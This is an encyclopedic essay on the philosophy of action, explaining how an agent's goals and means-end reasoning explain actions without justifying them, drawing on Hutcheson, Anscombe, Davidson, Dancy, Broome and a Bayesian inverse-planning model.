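# Explaining an action by its goals and justifying it by norms

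## Why an action was done and whether it was right

To explain an action is to say why the agent did it, usually by naming the agent's goal and the belief that the action would serve it, as in "She ran to the station to catch the last train." To justify an action is to show that it was right, or at least permissible, by some standard. Explanation belongs mainly to the philosophy of action and justification to ethics, but everyday English doesn't separate them clearly, since "Why did you do that?" can be a request for either. A manager who says she dismissed someone "to cut costs" has explained the dismissal without addressing whether she was entitled to do it.

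In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, James Lenman uses an invented case to distinguish explaining an action from justifying it. Galahad is sticking pins in the Paraguayan flag. He hates Paraguayans, thinks them evil and wants to destroy them. An acquaintance who hoped to make this hatred harmless has persuaded him that sticking pins in their flag is the most efficient way to destroy them. This explains Galahad's behaviour but doesn't justify it, because his goal is indefensible and his method is useless.

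Those faults are separate. If pins in flags really did kill people, Galahad's belief would be true and his choice of means would be sound. His act would then be mass murder, but the explanation of why he did it would be the same.

In the other case, Lancelot campaigns to save the rainforest, though he does not much care about it. He is in love with Guinevere, believes that she cares about the rainforest a great deal, and hopes to impress her. But campaigning does not impress her at all, and marriage to her would make him miserable. So the considerations that move Lancelot justify his campaigning no better than Galahad's justify the pins. Yet the forest may well be worth saving, and the campaign may be effective. If so, there are excellent reasons for Lancelot to campaign, but they have nothing to do with why he does it.

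An action can therefore be explained without being justified, and an available justification may not explain why anyone acted. Lenman adds, following Michael Woods, that reasons can favour actions nobody ever performs. For example, there may be a very good reason for you to ring your brother tonight even if you don't ring him and there is no phone call to explain.

### Goals, means and norms

A goal, or end, is a state of affairs an agent is trying to bring about. Galahad's goal is to destroy a people, while Lancelot wants to marry Guinevere and, as a step toward that, to win her good opinion. Means-end reasoning is working out which actions would bring about a goal and choosing among them on that basis. Both men do some reasoning of this kind, but they do it badly.

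A norm is a standard that requires, permits or forbids conduct, such as a law, a moral principle or a custom. A practice is not a norm in this sense just because it is common. Someone can reason correctly from a goal to the most effective means without consulting any norm about which goals are worth having or what one may do to other people to achieve them. This is the basic reason to suspect that a goal cannot show that an act was right, however well it explains the act.

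### Three kinds of reason

The word "reason" covers up the difference, because we use it on both sides. Philosophers now commonly separate three uses.

A *normative reason* is a fact that counts in favour of an action, whether or not the agent notices it. The fact that a building is on fire is a normative reason to leave, even for someone asleep on the top floor. A *motivating reason* is a consideration the agent acted on, whether or not it was true or good. An *explanatory reason* is any fact that explains why the agent acted, including facts about her beliefs and goals.

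Many writers treat motivating and explanatory reasons as the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) uses Othello to show why one might distinguish them. Othello kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. She has not been, so there is no normative reason for what he does, and the entry leaves aside whether infidelity could ever favour killing someone. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, which he broods on and would cite if asked why he killed her. Because that infidelity never happened, the explanatory reason is the fact that he *believes* she has been unfaithful.

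A goal is something the agent is trying to bring about, not a consideration she acts in the light of, so on this strict usage it is not a motivating reason. It still motivates her, and the fact that she has it helps to explain what she does. Ordinary speech is looser and counts goals as reasons too. Fogal, in *Deflationary Pluralism about Motivating Reasons*, points out that we can give Rachel's reason for going into law by saying that it pays well or that she does it to make money. The first is true only if the law does pay well. The second, which cites a goal (Fogal calls it a teleological reason), can be true even if Rachel changes career before she is ever paid. Goals are useful in explanation partly because they can explain failed attempts, including hopeless ones like Galahad's.

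Fogal holds that in ordinary talk, reasons are always answers to why-questions, and that the kinds of reason differ partly in which question they answer. He concedes that this is most controversial for normative reasons. It works well as a rough guide, as the encyclopedia's example of a sugar tax shows. A Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, introduces a tax on sugary drinks. She should do so because it will reduce obesity in children. That may also be why she did it, in which case a single fact answers both questions. But suppose the Chancellor is corrupt, and introduces the tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The benefit to the company then answers why she did it but not why she should, at least as Chancellor. The effect on obesity still favours the tax as much as it did before.

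The words "as Chancellor" matter because a gain to the family firm might well count in favour of something she did as a private investor. It does not count in favour of what she does as Chancellor, because that is a public office with norms about what its powers are for. So whether a fact counts in favour of an act can depend on the norms that apply to the agent, as well as on the fact and the goal.

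Jonathan Dancy, whose *Practical Reality* (2000) started much of the current debate, takes cases like the honest Chancellor's to show that "normative" and "motivating" describe two roles that a single reason can play. Other philosophers hold that normative and motivating reasons are different kinds of thing, since normative reasons are facts about the world and motivating reasons are states of the agent's mind. The point about goals holds on either view, because finding out what moved the Chancellor is a separate inquiry from finding out what favours the tax.

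Some explanations of behaviour don't mention the agent's reasons. In Lenman's examples, a man snaps at a friend because he has not slept, and another comes home early because he forgot he had promised not to. Agents can also be unaware of their reasons, as when a vain person chooses one shop over another without realising that he does so because it has a mirror. Explanation by reasons still has a special place because it seems to apply to everything we do intentionally. In Donald Davidson's account, which is the most influential, such an explanation combines a desire and a belief.

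The contrast between subjective and objective reasons is easy to confuse with the one between explaining and justifying. Someone who takes the liquid in a bottle for water has a *subjective* reason to drink it, a reason given the situation as he understands it. If the bottle holds petrol, he has no *objective* reason to drink it. Lenman stresses that both kinds are justifying reasons. They differ in whether we judge the act by the facts or by the agent's view of the facts. Judging Galahad by his own view of the facts would help defend only his use of the pins. His mistake about what they do might be innocent, but he would still be trying to kill a great many people.

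### A reason for the act and the verdict on the act

A reason can count in favour of an act without making the act right. Suppose you think of a joke that is funny, which is a reason to tell it, but that will embarrass someone at the table, which is a reason not to. Each is a *pro tanto reason*, one that counts for or against an action to some extent and that other reasons can outweigh. If the embarrassment matters more than the laugh, you ought to keep the joke to yourself. If neither reason defeats the other, you may tell it but don't have to. An act's *overall justification* is the verdict, based on all the relevant reasons, that it was permissible or right.

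A reason for an action is still a reason when other reasons outweigh it. In Lenman's example, the pleasure of a cigarette is a reason to smoke it, however strong the reasons against. "Justify" can therefore mean either giving a reason in favour of an action or showing that the action was right. The guest who tells the joke and afterwards says "but it was funny" has justified telling it only in the first, weaker sense. Much of the argument about whether ends justify means relies on treating "there was something to be said for it" as if it meant "it was all right to do".

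The idea of weighing reasons has limits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think that certain moral reasons silence competing reasons rather than outweigh them. On this view, if an act would take an innocent life, its convenience no longer counts in its favour at all. If they are right, a forbidden means can cancel the support that the goal would otherwise have given the act. Philosophers also disagree about which facts should be weighed. Judith Thomson imagined a person whose light switch, by a freak coincidence, will cause a flash that badly burns the neighbour. Thomson thought that this counts against flipping the switch even though no one could have known about it. Many find this hard to accept, and some of them restrict the relevant reasons to facts the agent could have known.

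### Where the distinction comes from

Philosophers often credit the distinction to Francis Hutcheson, who drew it in *Illustrations on the Moral Sense* (1728). When we ask for the reason for an action, he writes, we sometimes want a truth about it that excites the agent to do it. He called this an exciting reason. A lover of luxury, for example, pursues wealth because it buys pleasures. At other times we want a justifying reason, a truth that wins our approval of the action. We might approve of risking one's life in a just war because it helps to preserve one's honest countrymen, or because it is evidence of public spirit. Hutcheson argued that exciting reasons presuppose affections, since nobody pursues an end without wanting something, and that justifying reasons presuppose a moral sense, his term for a natural capacity to approve of kindness and the acts that flow from it.

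Hutcheson also argued that showing an action is fit to attain an end does not justify it, because "the worst Actions may be conducive to their Ends". Justifying reasons must therefore be about the ends themselves, and above all about the ultimate ones, which we want for their own sake. This argument needs only the observation that wicked acts can achieve their ends, so one can accept it without believing in a moral sense.

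Dancy doubts that Hutcheson drew the modern distinction between reasons that favour an action and reasons that explain it, and Tilley (2012), in *Exciting Reasons and Moral Rationalism in Hutcheson’s Illustrations upon the Moral Sense*, gives a ground for the doubt. On Tilley's reading, an exciting reason is a fact about an action through which the agent's reasoning recommends it, given what she already wants. Such a fact can recommend an action even to someone who is thinking badly and so isn't moved by it. An exciting reason is therefore a kind of normative reason, the kind that points to an effective means, and doesn't merely explain what moved the agent. If so, Hutcheson was distinguishing two ways of favouring an action, that it serves the agent's ends and that it deserves approval, rather than distinguishing favouring an action from explaining it.

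The text gives some support to both readings. His definition refers to what excites the agent to act, which sounds like motivation alone. But he also describes the person who "acts reasonably" as one who forms true opinions about what her actions will lead to and picks the one that gets her most of what she wants, and a person can fail to meet that standard. Tilley's reading fits this description better. The point is of more than historical interest because later philosophers disagree about whether an act's serving your ends is *already* something in its favour.

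The distinction between explaining and justifying an action took its present shape in 1958. Kurt Baier, in *The Moral Point of View*, observed that we think about reasons when we justify, when we explain and when we deliberate. Deliberation links the other two, because a person deciding what to do looks for good reasons, and if she acts on her decision, those reasons can later explain what she did. In the same year, William Frankena used the distinction to criticize internalism, the view that what a person ought to do, or has reason to do, depends on what can motivate her. He said that internalists had confused motivating reasons with justifying ones. The fact that motivating reasons depend on the agent's motives does not imply that justifying reasons do too.

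Dancy criticizes Frankena's version too, and Lenman agrees that it confuses the contrast between justifying and motivating reasons with the contrast between moral and nonmoral ones. A rotting tooth, for example, is a good normative reason to see a dentist, but not a moral one. *Justifying Reasons, Motivating Reasons, and Agent Relativism in Ethics* (Tilley 2004) examines an argument of the kind Frankena attacked, which makes a person's moral requirements depend on her interests or desires. Frankena took "reason" to mean either a motive or a reason for regarding an act as right. Tilley replies that it can also mean a reason *for a person to act*, which is broader than a motive and narrower than a reason to think that she ought to. Restated with that meaning throughout, the argument is valid and its premises are at least plausible. It may still be wrong, but pointing out an ambiguity does not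 refute it. One can therefore distinguish sharply between explaining and justifying an action and still hold that what justifies it ultimately depends on what the agent wants.

Nearly all philosophers who write on reasons now accept the distinction, but they have never quite settled on terms for it. An earlier edition of Lenman's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Dancy prefers "normative" to "justifying", partly because people also call a consideration justifying when it excuses the agent without counting in favour of the act.

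### How much a goal can contribute

The remaining disagreement is about what, if anything, a goal contributes to justification. The claim that goals explain an action without justifying it has three versions of differing strength.

1. The weak thesis: a goal never suffices for overall justification. That an act served what the agent was after does not show that the act was permissible.
2. The middle thesis: a goal counts in favour of an act only if the goal is itself worthwhile, or at least permissible.
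3. The strong thesis: having a goal adds no reason at all. Whatever favours the act favours it just as much for someone who has not adopted the goal.

The example of Galahad establishes the weak thesis, provided his pins work. If serving the agent's goal were enough to make an act permissible, his use of the pins would be permissible, which it is not. So whenever an act that serves a goal is permissible, something besides the goal must help make it so, even if it is only the absence of any reason against the act. We can still concede, though many people find the idea repugnant, that Galahad's hatred gives him *some* reason to use the pins, a weak one that his victims' lives vastly outweigh.

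According to the middle thesis, a murderous goal gives a person no reason to act, not even one that other reasons outweigh. The thesis can require that a goal be permissible or, more demandingly, that it be worthwhile. A man who wants to own one of every bus ticket printed in his town in 1974 has a permissible goal, but possibly a worthless one. His goal gives him a reason to go to the flea market on Sunday if permissibility is enough, but it may give him none if the goal must be worthwhile.

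The strong thesis implies that a campaigner who has made saving the rainforest her aim in life has, other things being equal, no more reason to campaign than Lancelot has. The forest's value was already there for both of them, and her adopting the goal adds nothing to it. That is plausible about rainforests, but less obviously right about someone who could equally well have taken up the oboe or the cello and has settled on the oboe. She now seems to have a reason to buy reeds that she did not have before she chose it.

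Rival theories of normative reasons disagree about these claims. In their simplest form, desire-based theories hold that a reason is a fact that helps to explain why an act would achieve something the agent desires. Defenders of desire-based theories can accept the weak thesis, since desires conflict and some reasons are outweighed, but the simplest form contradicts the middle and strong theses. Value-based theories hold instead that the act must achieve something valuable. This implies the middle thesis in its more demanding form. It also makes the strong thesis tempting, because if the value of the end already provides the reason, it is hard to see what the agent's desire for it could add.

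## How goals and means-end reasoning explain an action

Hardly anyone doubts that goals explain actions, whatever they contribute to justification. Philosophers of action are still divided between two accounts of how goals do this, one published by G. E. M. Anscombe in 1957 and the other by Donald Davidson in 1963. Davidson was arguing against Anscombe, among others.

### Anscombe's question "Why?"

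Anscombe came to the subject through her opposition to Oxford's plan to honour Harry Truman, who ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, which quotes John Haldane, she decided that Truman's defenders had failed to understand the nature of what he did. In moving his hand, a person may also be intentionally directing the deaths of others.

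Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. In a passage quoted in O'Brien's *Actions and questions*, Anscombe says this is the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. She sees that this threatens to be circular, because "reason for acting" needs explaining too, so she works through the answers people give. Someone who says "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" has named a cause but no reason. Someone who says "I didn't know I was doing that" rejects the question.

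With other answers, the agent accepts the question "Why?". "To end the war" names a goal, "They attacked us first" names a past harm, and "Out of curiosity" puts the act in a certain light. Goals are therefore only some of the reasons people give for what they do intentionally. Someone who answers "No particular reason" also accepts the question, but Anscombe argues that if this were the only answer anyone ever gave, there would be no intentional action.

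Anscombe's main example is a man moving his arm up and down at a pump. If we ask why he is moving his arm, the answer is that he is pumping water. If we ask why he is pumping, the answer is that he is filling the tank of a house, and if we ask why he is doing that, the answer is that the water is poisoned and he means to kill the people inside. Each answer redescribes what he is already doing and gives the intention behind the previous description. Means-end reasoning follows the same steps as this explanation by goals, but in reverse, from the deaths he wants to the water supply, the pump and finally his arm. Anscombe holds that this order exists even if he never went through the steps in his head.

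Many true descriptions of what the man is doing fall outside the order. For example, he may be casting an odd shadow on the rock behind him without intending to. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* gives the example of Oedipus, who intentionally strikes a man and, with the same blow, unintentionally strikes his father. A goal therefore explains an act only under some descriptions. The description also matters for justification, since a person who defends "filling the tank" has not yet defended poisoning a household.

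Anscombe also imagines that the man knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. That answer doesn't mark the poisoning as intentional, so if he is sincere, it is not part of his intention. But she doubts that people can determine their intentions just by what they say. Even if his answer is honest, he has still knowingly poisoned the people in the house.

### Davidson's pro attitudes, beliefs and causes

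In the early 1960s many philosophers were convinced that reasons could not be causes. In an example from *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they held that "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" does not cite the decision as a cause of the kneeling. Davidson's paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", reprinted as the opening essay of *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001), did the most to overturn that consensus.

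Davidson calls an explanation that gives the agent's reason a "rationalization", without suggesting that anyone made the reason up afterwards. Each rationalization depends on what he calls a primary reason, which consists of the agent's *pro attitude* toward actions of a certain kind and her belief that her action is of that kind. For example, she wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. Speakers usually mention one part and leave the other implied. A sailor who says that easing the jib will stop the mainsail from backing needn't add that she wants to stop it.

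The belief connects the agent's end to the means. Someone who pulls weeds because he wants a beautiful lawn has an end that is not itself an action, and he believes that weeding will help bring it about. As in Anscombe's account, the explanation holds only under some descriptions of the action. If someone flips a switch because she wants light, and the light also warns a prowler that somebody is home, then she has warned the prowler, but her wanting light doesn't explain her doing that.

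Davidson's "pro attitudes" include urges and passing fancies, and also moral views, aesthetic principles and social conventions, so far as these are attitudes of the agent. A norm can therefore appear in an explanation. Suppose James goes to church to please his mother. He may enjoy pleasing her, or he may think it his duty, and we can't tell which from his intention. If he thinks it his duty, a norm is part of the reason he goes. But he goes because he *accepts* the norm, and this would explain his going equally well if he had no such duty.

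An attitude and a belief can fit an act without explaining it. Suppose, to adapt one of Davidson's examples, that a woman poisons Charles. She wants to spare him pain, and she also wants him out of the way. Each desire, together with the belief that poison will achieve this, makes sense of her act, but she may have acted on only one of them. Since both fit, something else must make that one her reason, and Davidson's answer is that it caused the act. He thinks she could be wrong about which motive it was, particularly when one is more flattering.

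Davidson's opponents hoped instead to explain acts by placing them in a pattern. A. I. Melden's example was a driver who raises his arm as he approaches a turn. Under the rules of the road, raising his arm counts as signalling, and Melden thought that seeing this was enough to explain the act. Davidson replied that the driver might know that he ought to signal, and how, yet raise his arm for some other reason. The pattern therefore leaves open whether the driver's reason to signal was the reason he raised his arm.

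Davidson also had to answer several arguments that reasons are the wrong sort of thing to be causes.

- Wants and beliefs are states, the objection ran, whereas causes are events. He pointed out that we say a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect, which is a state. In any case there is usually an event nearby, such as the driver's noticing that his turn has come.
- Causes require laws, and no strict law connects wanting something with doing it. Davidson agreed that there is no such law but denied that we need to know one. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, some law covers the two events, but nobody expects it to mention newspapers, or even hurricanes.
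- Melden feared that causes would turn an agent into a helpless victim of what goes on inside him. Davidson saw no reason why they should, when the causes in question are the agent's own reasons.

A want and a belief can cause a movement that would satisfy the want without the person acting intentionally, and Davidson never solved this problem. In "Freedom to Act" (1973), a later essay in the same collection, he describes a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens, but he does not let go intentionally. The want and belief must therefore cause the action in the right way, and Davidson gave up hope of saying in general what the right way is.

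Anscombe denies that a motive is a cause. She still distinguishes a man who moves his arm *because* he is pumping from one who merely does both at once, but she locates the difference in the order of his descriptions and in his knowledge of what he is doing. It is harder to see what she can say about Charles. Both motives lead to the same death through the same movements, and if the poisoner can be mistaken about which one she acted on, asking her won't settle the question.

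### "Anaemic" justification

Davidson grants his opponents that explaining an action by reasons always involves some justifying. He writes that every rationalization justifies in an "irreducible—though somewhat anaemic—sense", since from the agent's point of view there was something to be said for the act. He means that we can turn the agent's attitude and belief into the premises of a syllogism. For Galahad, who stuck pins in a flag in order to destroy the Paraguayans, the premises are that anything that helps to destroy Paraguayans is to that extent desirable, and that sticking pins in their flag helps to destroy them. It follows validly that sticking pins in the flag is to that extent desirable, although both premises are false.

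This is a very small concession. Normative reasons are facts, but nothing in Davidson's syllogism has to be a fact. Galahad's pins achieve nothing, so he has no normative reason to use them even on the simplest desire-based theory, though he still has a justification in the anaemic sense.

The agent need not think the act worth doing either. Davidson says a man may have had a yen all his life to drink a can of paint, and may give in to it without believing even then that it is worth doing. The yen still explains why he drinks it. Davidson's next essay is about weakness of will, where people intentionally act against their own judgement of what would be best. On his account, they can still have reasons for what they do. So justification in the anaemic sense doesn't amount to overall justification, even by the agent's own standards. It guarantees only that we can understand what she saw in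 the act, or at least what drew her to it.

An explanation can sound like a justification because people often explain their actions by stating a fact and leaving out their belief in it. "It will soothe your nerves" explains why I am pouring you a drink and, if true, also supports my choice. "You stepped on my toes" can likewise both explain and justify my stepping on yours. Davidson argues that your stepping on my toes does neither unless I believe that you did it, but that the belief alone explains what I did, whether it is true or false. You could accept that explanation without agreeing that people may retaliate in this way.

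### What moved Othello

An agent's belief can explain an action without being the agent's reason for it. Othello's belief that Desdemona was unfaithful is false, but it explains why he killed her as well as a true belief would. What moved him, though, was the supposed infidelity itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he reasons about what Desdemona has or hasn't done, never about whether he believes this or that. His jealousy and his desire to kill her rest on the same thought about her. A friend who wanted to stop him would have had to argue about the handkerchief rather than about his state of mind.

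What explains an act can differ from what moved the agent, even when nobody is mistaken. Alvarez (2009), in *How many kinds of reasons?*, gives the example of Fred, who donates a lot to charity because he is generous. His generosity explains his giving, but he does not consider it when he gives. A man whose reason for giving was that he was generous would be a rather different kind of person. Alvarez concludes that motivating and explaining are different roles, and that one reason may fill both on some occasions but not on others.

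For much of the twentieth century, the dominant view was *psychologism*, which holds that motivating reasons are mental states of the agent. The standard example is Davidson's primary reason, which consists of a pro attitude and a belief. Othello, for instance, wanted to defend his honour and believed that this required Desdemona's death. Psychologism is attractive because, without some such pair of states, it is hard to see how anything about Desdemona could have moved him.

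Jonathan Dancy used what he calls the normative constraint to attack psychologism, the view that our motivating reasons are mental states. It must be possible to act for a good reason, so whatever moves an agent must be the sort of thing that could count in favour of her act. On his view, how things are in the world counts in favour of acts, for example that the building is on fire or that the child is hungry. A mental state, unlike the child's being hungry, isn't a way the world might be. So if psychologism were true, Dancy argues, the reasons why we act could never be among the reasons in favour of acting.

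Treating motivating reasons as facts *about* the agent's mind, such as the fact that Jo believes she is late, seems to meet the constraint, since facts can favour actions. But people seldom act for such reasons. A man does if he goes to his doctor because he is convinced that the security services are after him and recognises that this conviction is a symptom. Jo, however, runs because (as she supposes) she is late.

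Susanne Mantel has a different reply, which is that Dancy assumes too much in requiring that the motivating reason and the good reason be the same thing. She thinks it might be enough that they correspond, so that a person acts for a good reason when she acts on a mental state whose content matches it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry objects that if the *content* of the belief motivates the person, Mantel has given up psychologism, because a content is not a mental state. If the state itself motivates the person, the entry finds it unclear how Mantel has engaged with Dancy's objection. This second criticism seems too quick. Mantel denies that acting for a good reason requires identity, and Dancy's argument depends on that requirement, so he needs to show that correspondence is not enough.

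Psychologism is nevertheless a minority view now, though its rivals also have trouble with Othello. If motivating reasons have to be facts, Othello had none and acted on something he merely took for a reason. If they can be false propositions, he had one, but then we have to say that his reason was that Desdemona had been unfaithful, even though she hadn't been, which sounds like a contradiction.

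None of these positions makes what moved Othello a better justification for what he did. Dancy's constraint comes closest to linking motivation and justification, but it requires only that a motivating reason be the *kind* of thing that could favour an act. The reason need not be true, and it need not favour the act even if it were true.

### The guise of the good

Davidson's idea that there is "something to be said for the action" is related to a much older doctrine, the guise of the good, which holds that anyone who acts intentionally sees the action as good in some way. If that doctrine is right, whenever we explain an action by its goals, we also report that the agent viewed it favourably, even if nobody else does.

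Anscombe defends a version of the doctrine. When a man says he wants something, we can ask what he wants it for, or what is desirable about it, until he gives what she calls a desirability characterization. If he wanted a saucer of mud and had no answer, we would be baffled. Once he has given a desirability characterization, the question "What for?" no longer applies. Her example is "It befits a Nazi to spend his last hour exterminating Jews," which tells us what the Nazi finds desirable about doing so. She adds that we can still attack the Nazi's reasoning even if it contains no fallacy, and that a desirability characterization does not compel anyone to want the thing.

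Anscombe asks for more than Davidson's anaemic sense of justification provides. *Intention*, as quoted in *On Desiring the Desirable* (published online in 2009), requires that the good the agent has in mind "must really be one of the many forms of good". The agent may be wrong only about whether the thing he wants has it. On this view, a villain's aims are intelligible because they involve some real good, such as honour or pleasure, however distorted.

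Critics have looked for people who act intentionally but see no good in what they are doing. For example, someone kicks a dishwasher in a rage, knowing that it won't help. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry reports Sergio Tenenbaum's reply that such cases count only against the claim that we must *believe* the act to be good. The kick may still appear good to the person at that moment.

Milton's Satan poses a more deliberate challenge, since he declares "evil be thou my good" and seems to want things because they are bad. Anscombe answers that he wants them for something other than their badness, which she calls "intact liberty in the unsubmissiveness of my will", a phrase quoted in Calvin Seminary's notes on Mary Midgley's *Wickedness* (1984). Liberty is a recognizable good, so his rebellion makes sense. That leaves open the question Midgley asks him, whether his dignity is really worth more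 than his whole happiness and that of all his followers.

Young children and animals are perhaps harder for the doctrine to accommodate, because they seem to act for reasons but presumably have no concept of the good.

Oderberg (2015), in *All for the Good*, expects the exchange of examples to end in stalemate, and notes that philosophers disagree about whether the thesis concerns action, intention, reasons or desire. He defends it from a general theory in which the good of any living thing is the fulfilment of its natural tendencies, and he admits that this is a lot to accept. Kieran Setiya rejects the thesis because he thinks we can explain what it is to act for a reason without it. The best argument for the thesis is that we can't make sense of an act in the way we expect for rational creatures if the explanation leaves out what the agent saw in it. The explanation is incomplete in this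 way for Warren Quinn's man, who turns on radios from a bare disposition. This argument is about what it takes to understand people, and the Nazi's answer meets its requirement because he says what he saw in the act.

### Working back from behaviour to goals

Observers usually have to infer an agent's goal. Daniel Dennett described how they do this in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). An observer who takes the intentional stance toward something treats it as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its needs, and then predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants in light of those beliefs. A chess player takes this stance when she expects a computer to protect its queen, even if she knows nothing about the program.

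The "ought" in this recipe shows that explanation by goals relies on some norms, namely standards of rationality such as believing what the evidence supports and choosing means that work. Davidson's later essays also make a normative concept of rationality central to attributing beliefs and desires to people. But a competent burglar meets these standards as well as a competent nurse does, so meeting them is not enough to justify an action.

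Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum turned the idea into a mathematical model in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009). Planning takes a goal and produces actions. Their model runs planning in reverse, using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | act) ∝ P(act | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is how likely the observer thought the goal was before seeing the act. P(act | goal) is how likely someone with that goal would be to act this way, which depends on means-end reasoning. The model assumes that agents tend to choose efficient routes to what they want, with some allowance for error, so a long detour counts against any goal that the agent could have reached directly. In the experiments, people watched a figure move through a simple maze toward one of several marked places and judged which it was heading for. Their judgements closely matched the model's predictions, especially when the model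 allowed the figure to change its goal on the way.

In an invented example, a man goes into a neighbour's house, and an observer knows that he has come for some medicine. He is either fetching it for the neighbour or stealing it. The observer knows the man slightly and starts with a probability of 0.8 that he is fetching it and 0.2 that he is stealing it. Then she sees that he goes in by the back door at night. She thinks someone fetching medicine would do that with probability 0.05, and a thief with probability 0.6.

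| Goal | P(goal) | P(back door at night, given goal) | Product | P(goal, given back door at night) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching the medicine | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Stealing the medicine | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.75 |

The products add up to 0.16, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Theft has gone from an unlikely explanation to the probable one because a thief was twelve times as likely to use the back door. If both goals had made the back door equally likely, the probability of theft would have stayed at 0.2. Similarly, the woman who poisoned Charles had two motives that made the act equally likely, so watching her do it cannot show which one moved her.

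The calculation has no term for whether theft is permissible. Suppose the medicine would save a child's life, the neighbour is hoarding it, and taking it would be right. The probability of theft is still 0.75. The observer's beliefs about the man could change it. If she knew he had strong scruples about stealing, and so started with a probability of theft of only 0.05, she would end up at about 0.39, whether or not his scruples were mistaken.

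## Why having a goal does not by itself give a reason to pursue it

Suppose the man at the back door wants the medicine and can get it by breaking in. It doesn't follow that he ought to break in. More generally, "A wants G" and "M brings about G" do not entail "A ought to do M". This applies a point from David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume complained that writers on morals slip from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be the case, without ever explaining how anyone could deduce an "ought" from an "is".

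In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), Niko Kolodny and John Brunero imagine a madman whose strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war and who knows that he can do it by pressing a certain button. Hardly anyone would conclude from these facts that he ought to press it. Simple desire-based theories imply that he ought to, but even a philosopher who accepts that conclusion needs a further premise, such as that people ought to do whatever will bring about what they most want. Adding this premise makes the argument valid, but it is itself a claim about what people ought to do, and the facts about the madman's desires and the button don't establish it. Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" therefore shows that the original argument lacks a premise, but it doesn't show that the missing premise is false.

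A madman who wants to start a war ought not to press the red button that would start it, even though pressing it coheres with his goal. This is easy to overlook because we say things like "If you want to start a war, you ought to press the red button, not the green one," which usually means only that the red button is the one that works. Kolodny and Brunero distinguish what the madman would have to do or intend for his attitudes and actions to cohere from what he has reason to do, which is what he would be asking if he stopped to deliberate.

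### The bootstrapping argument

A weaker version of the missing premise is more tempting. Perhaps adopting a goal gives a person *some* reason to pursue it, which other reasons may outweigh. The standard argument against this is the bootstrapping objection. Michael Bratman raised it in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), and John Broome developed it, and named it in Bratman's honour, in *Are Intentions Reasons?* (2001). It runs as follows:

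1. If adopting a goal gave an agent a reason to pursue it, agents could create reasons for themselves at will, simply by deciding to do things.
2. Agents cannot create reasons in this way.
3. So adopting a goal does not give an agent a reason to pursue it.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 1 is plausible if adopting a goal means forming an intention, as it does for Bratman and Broome, because a person can form an intention just by deciding. Desires mostly come and go without our deciding anything, so the argument challenges the view that reasons come from decisions but not the view that they come from desires.

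To support premise 2, Broome supposes that you have no reason for or against some act, and you happen to decide to do it. If your intention is a reason, you now have one reason to do the act and none against it, so you ought to do it. Broome finds it implausible that merely deciding to do something could make it something you ought to do.

*The Bootstrapping Objection* (Piller, 2013) closely examines Broome's other example, a trip to Paris. The reasons against going are slightly stronger than the reasons for it, but you miscalculate and decide to go. Shortly afterwards you notice the mistake. With invented numbers, the reasons against might have a weight of 10 and the reasons in favour a weight of 9. If your intention counted as a further reason with a weight of 2, the total in favour would be 11, and you ought to go ahead with a trip that you chose only because you miscalculated. Broome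 thinks you should change your mind.

He stipulates that you have invested nothing in the decision. If you had bought a ticket or told a friend to expect you, you might well have a new reason to go, but that reason would come from the money you spent or your friend's expectation, not from the intention itself.

Bratman's version concerns weakness of will. A person judges firmly that one goal is better than another, but gives in and adopts the worse one. If her intention gave her a further reason to take the means to the worse goal, her reasons might on balance favour doing what she still thinks is a mistake.

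A goal cannot give us reason to take the *means* to it without also giving us reason to achieve the goal itself. Stephen White argues for this in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning* with the example of deciding to rotate the square tiles on his bathroom floor by 90 degrees, which will leave the floor looking and working exactly as before. He would have to tear up the tiles, rotate them and stick them down again. If his decision gave him reason to do each of these things, it would give him reason to do everything that achieving the goal consists in. He would then have a reason to do something pointless just because he had decided to do it.

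White also explains why reasons shouldn't depend on decisions in this way. We weigh the reasons for and against different goals, including what each would require of us, to decide which to adopt. The decision should result from that weighing. If it also added weight to one side, we would have to know what we were going to choose before we could properly compare the options. The problem remains even if the new reason arises only after deliberation, because people reconsider, as in the Paris case, and someone checking whether she chose well shouldn't count having chosen a goal as a point in its favour.

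Piller thinks that every version of the bootstrapping objection fails. He points out that we create reasons at will when we make promises. If I promise to help you move house, I gain a reason to help, and there is nothing mysterious about this. We choose whether to make a promise, though not whether promises give reasons, and Piller suggests that intentions could work the same way. He is right that premise 2 cannot rest on a general principle that reasons never come from nothing. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because a promise gives another person a claim on me that I can't cancel just by changing my mind. I can cancel an intention whenever I like, and it is hard to see how a reason that vanishes when I change my mind could count against changing it.

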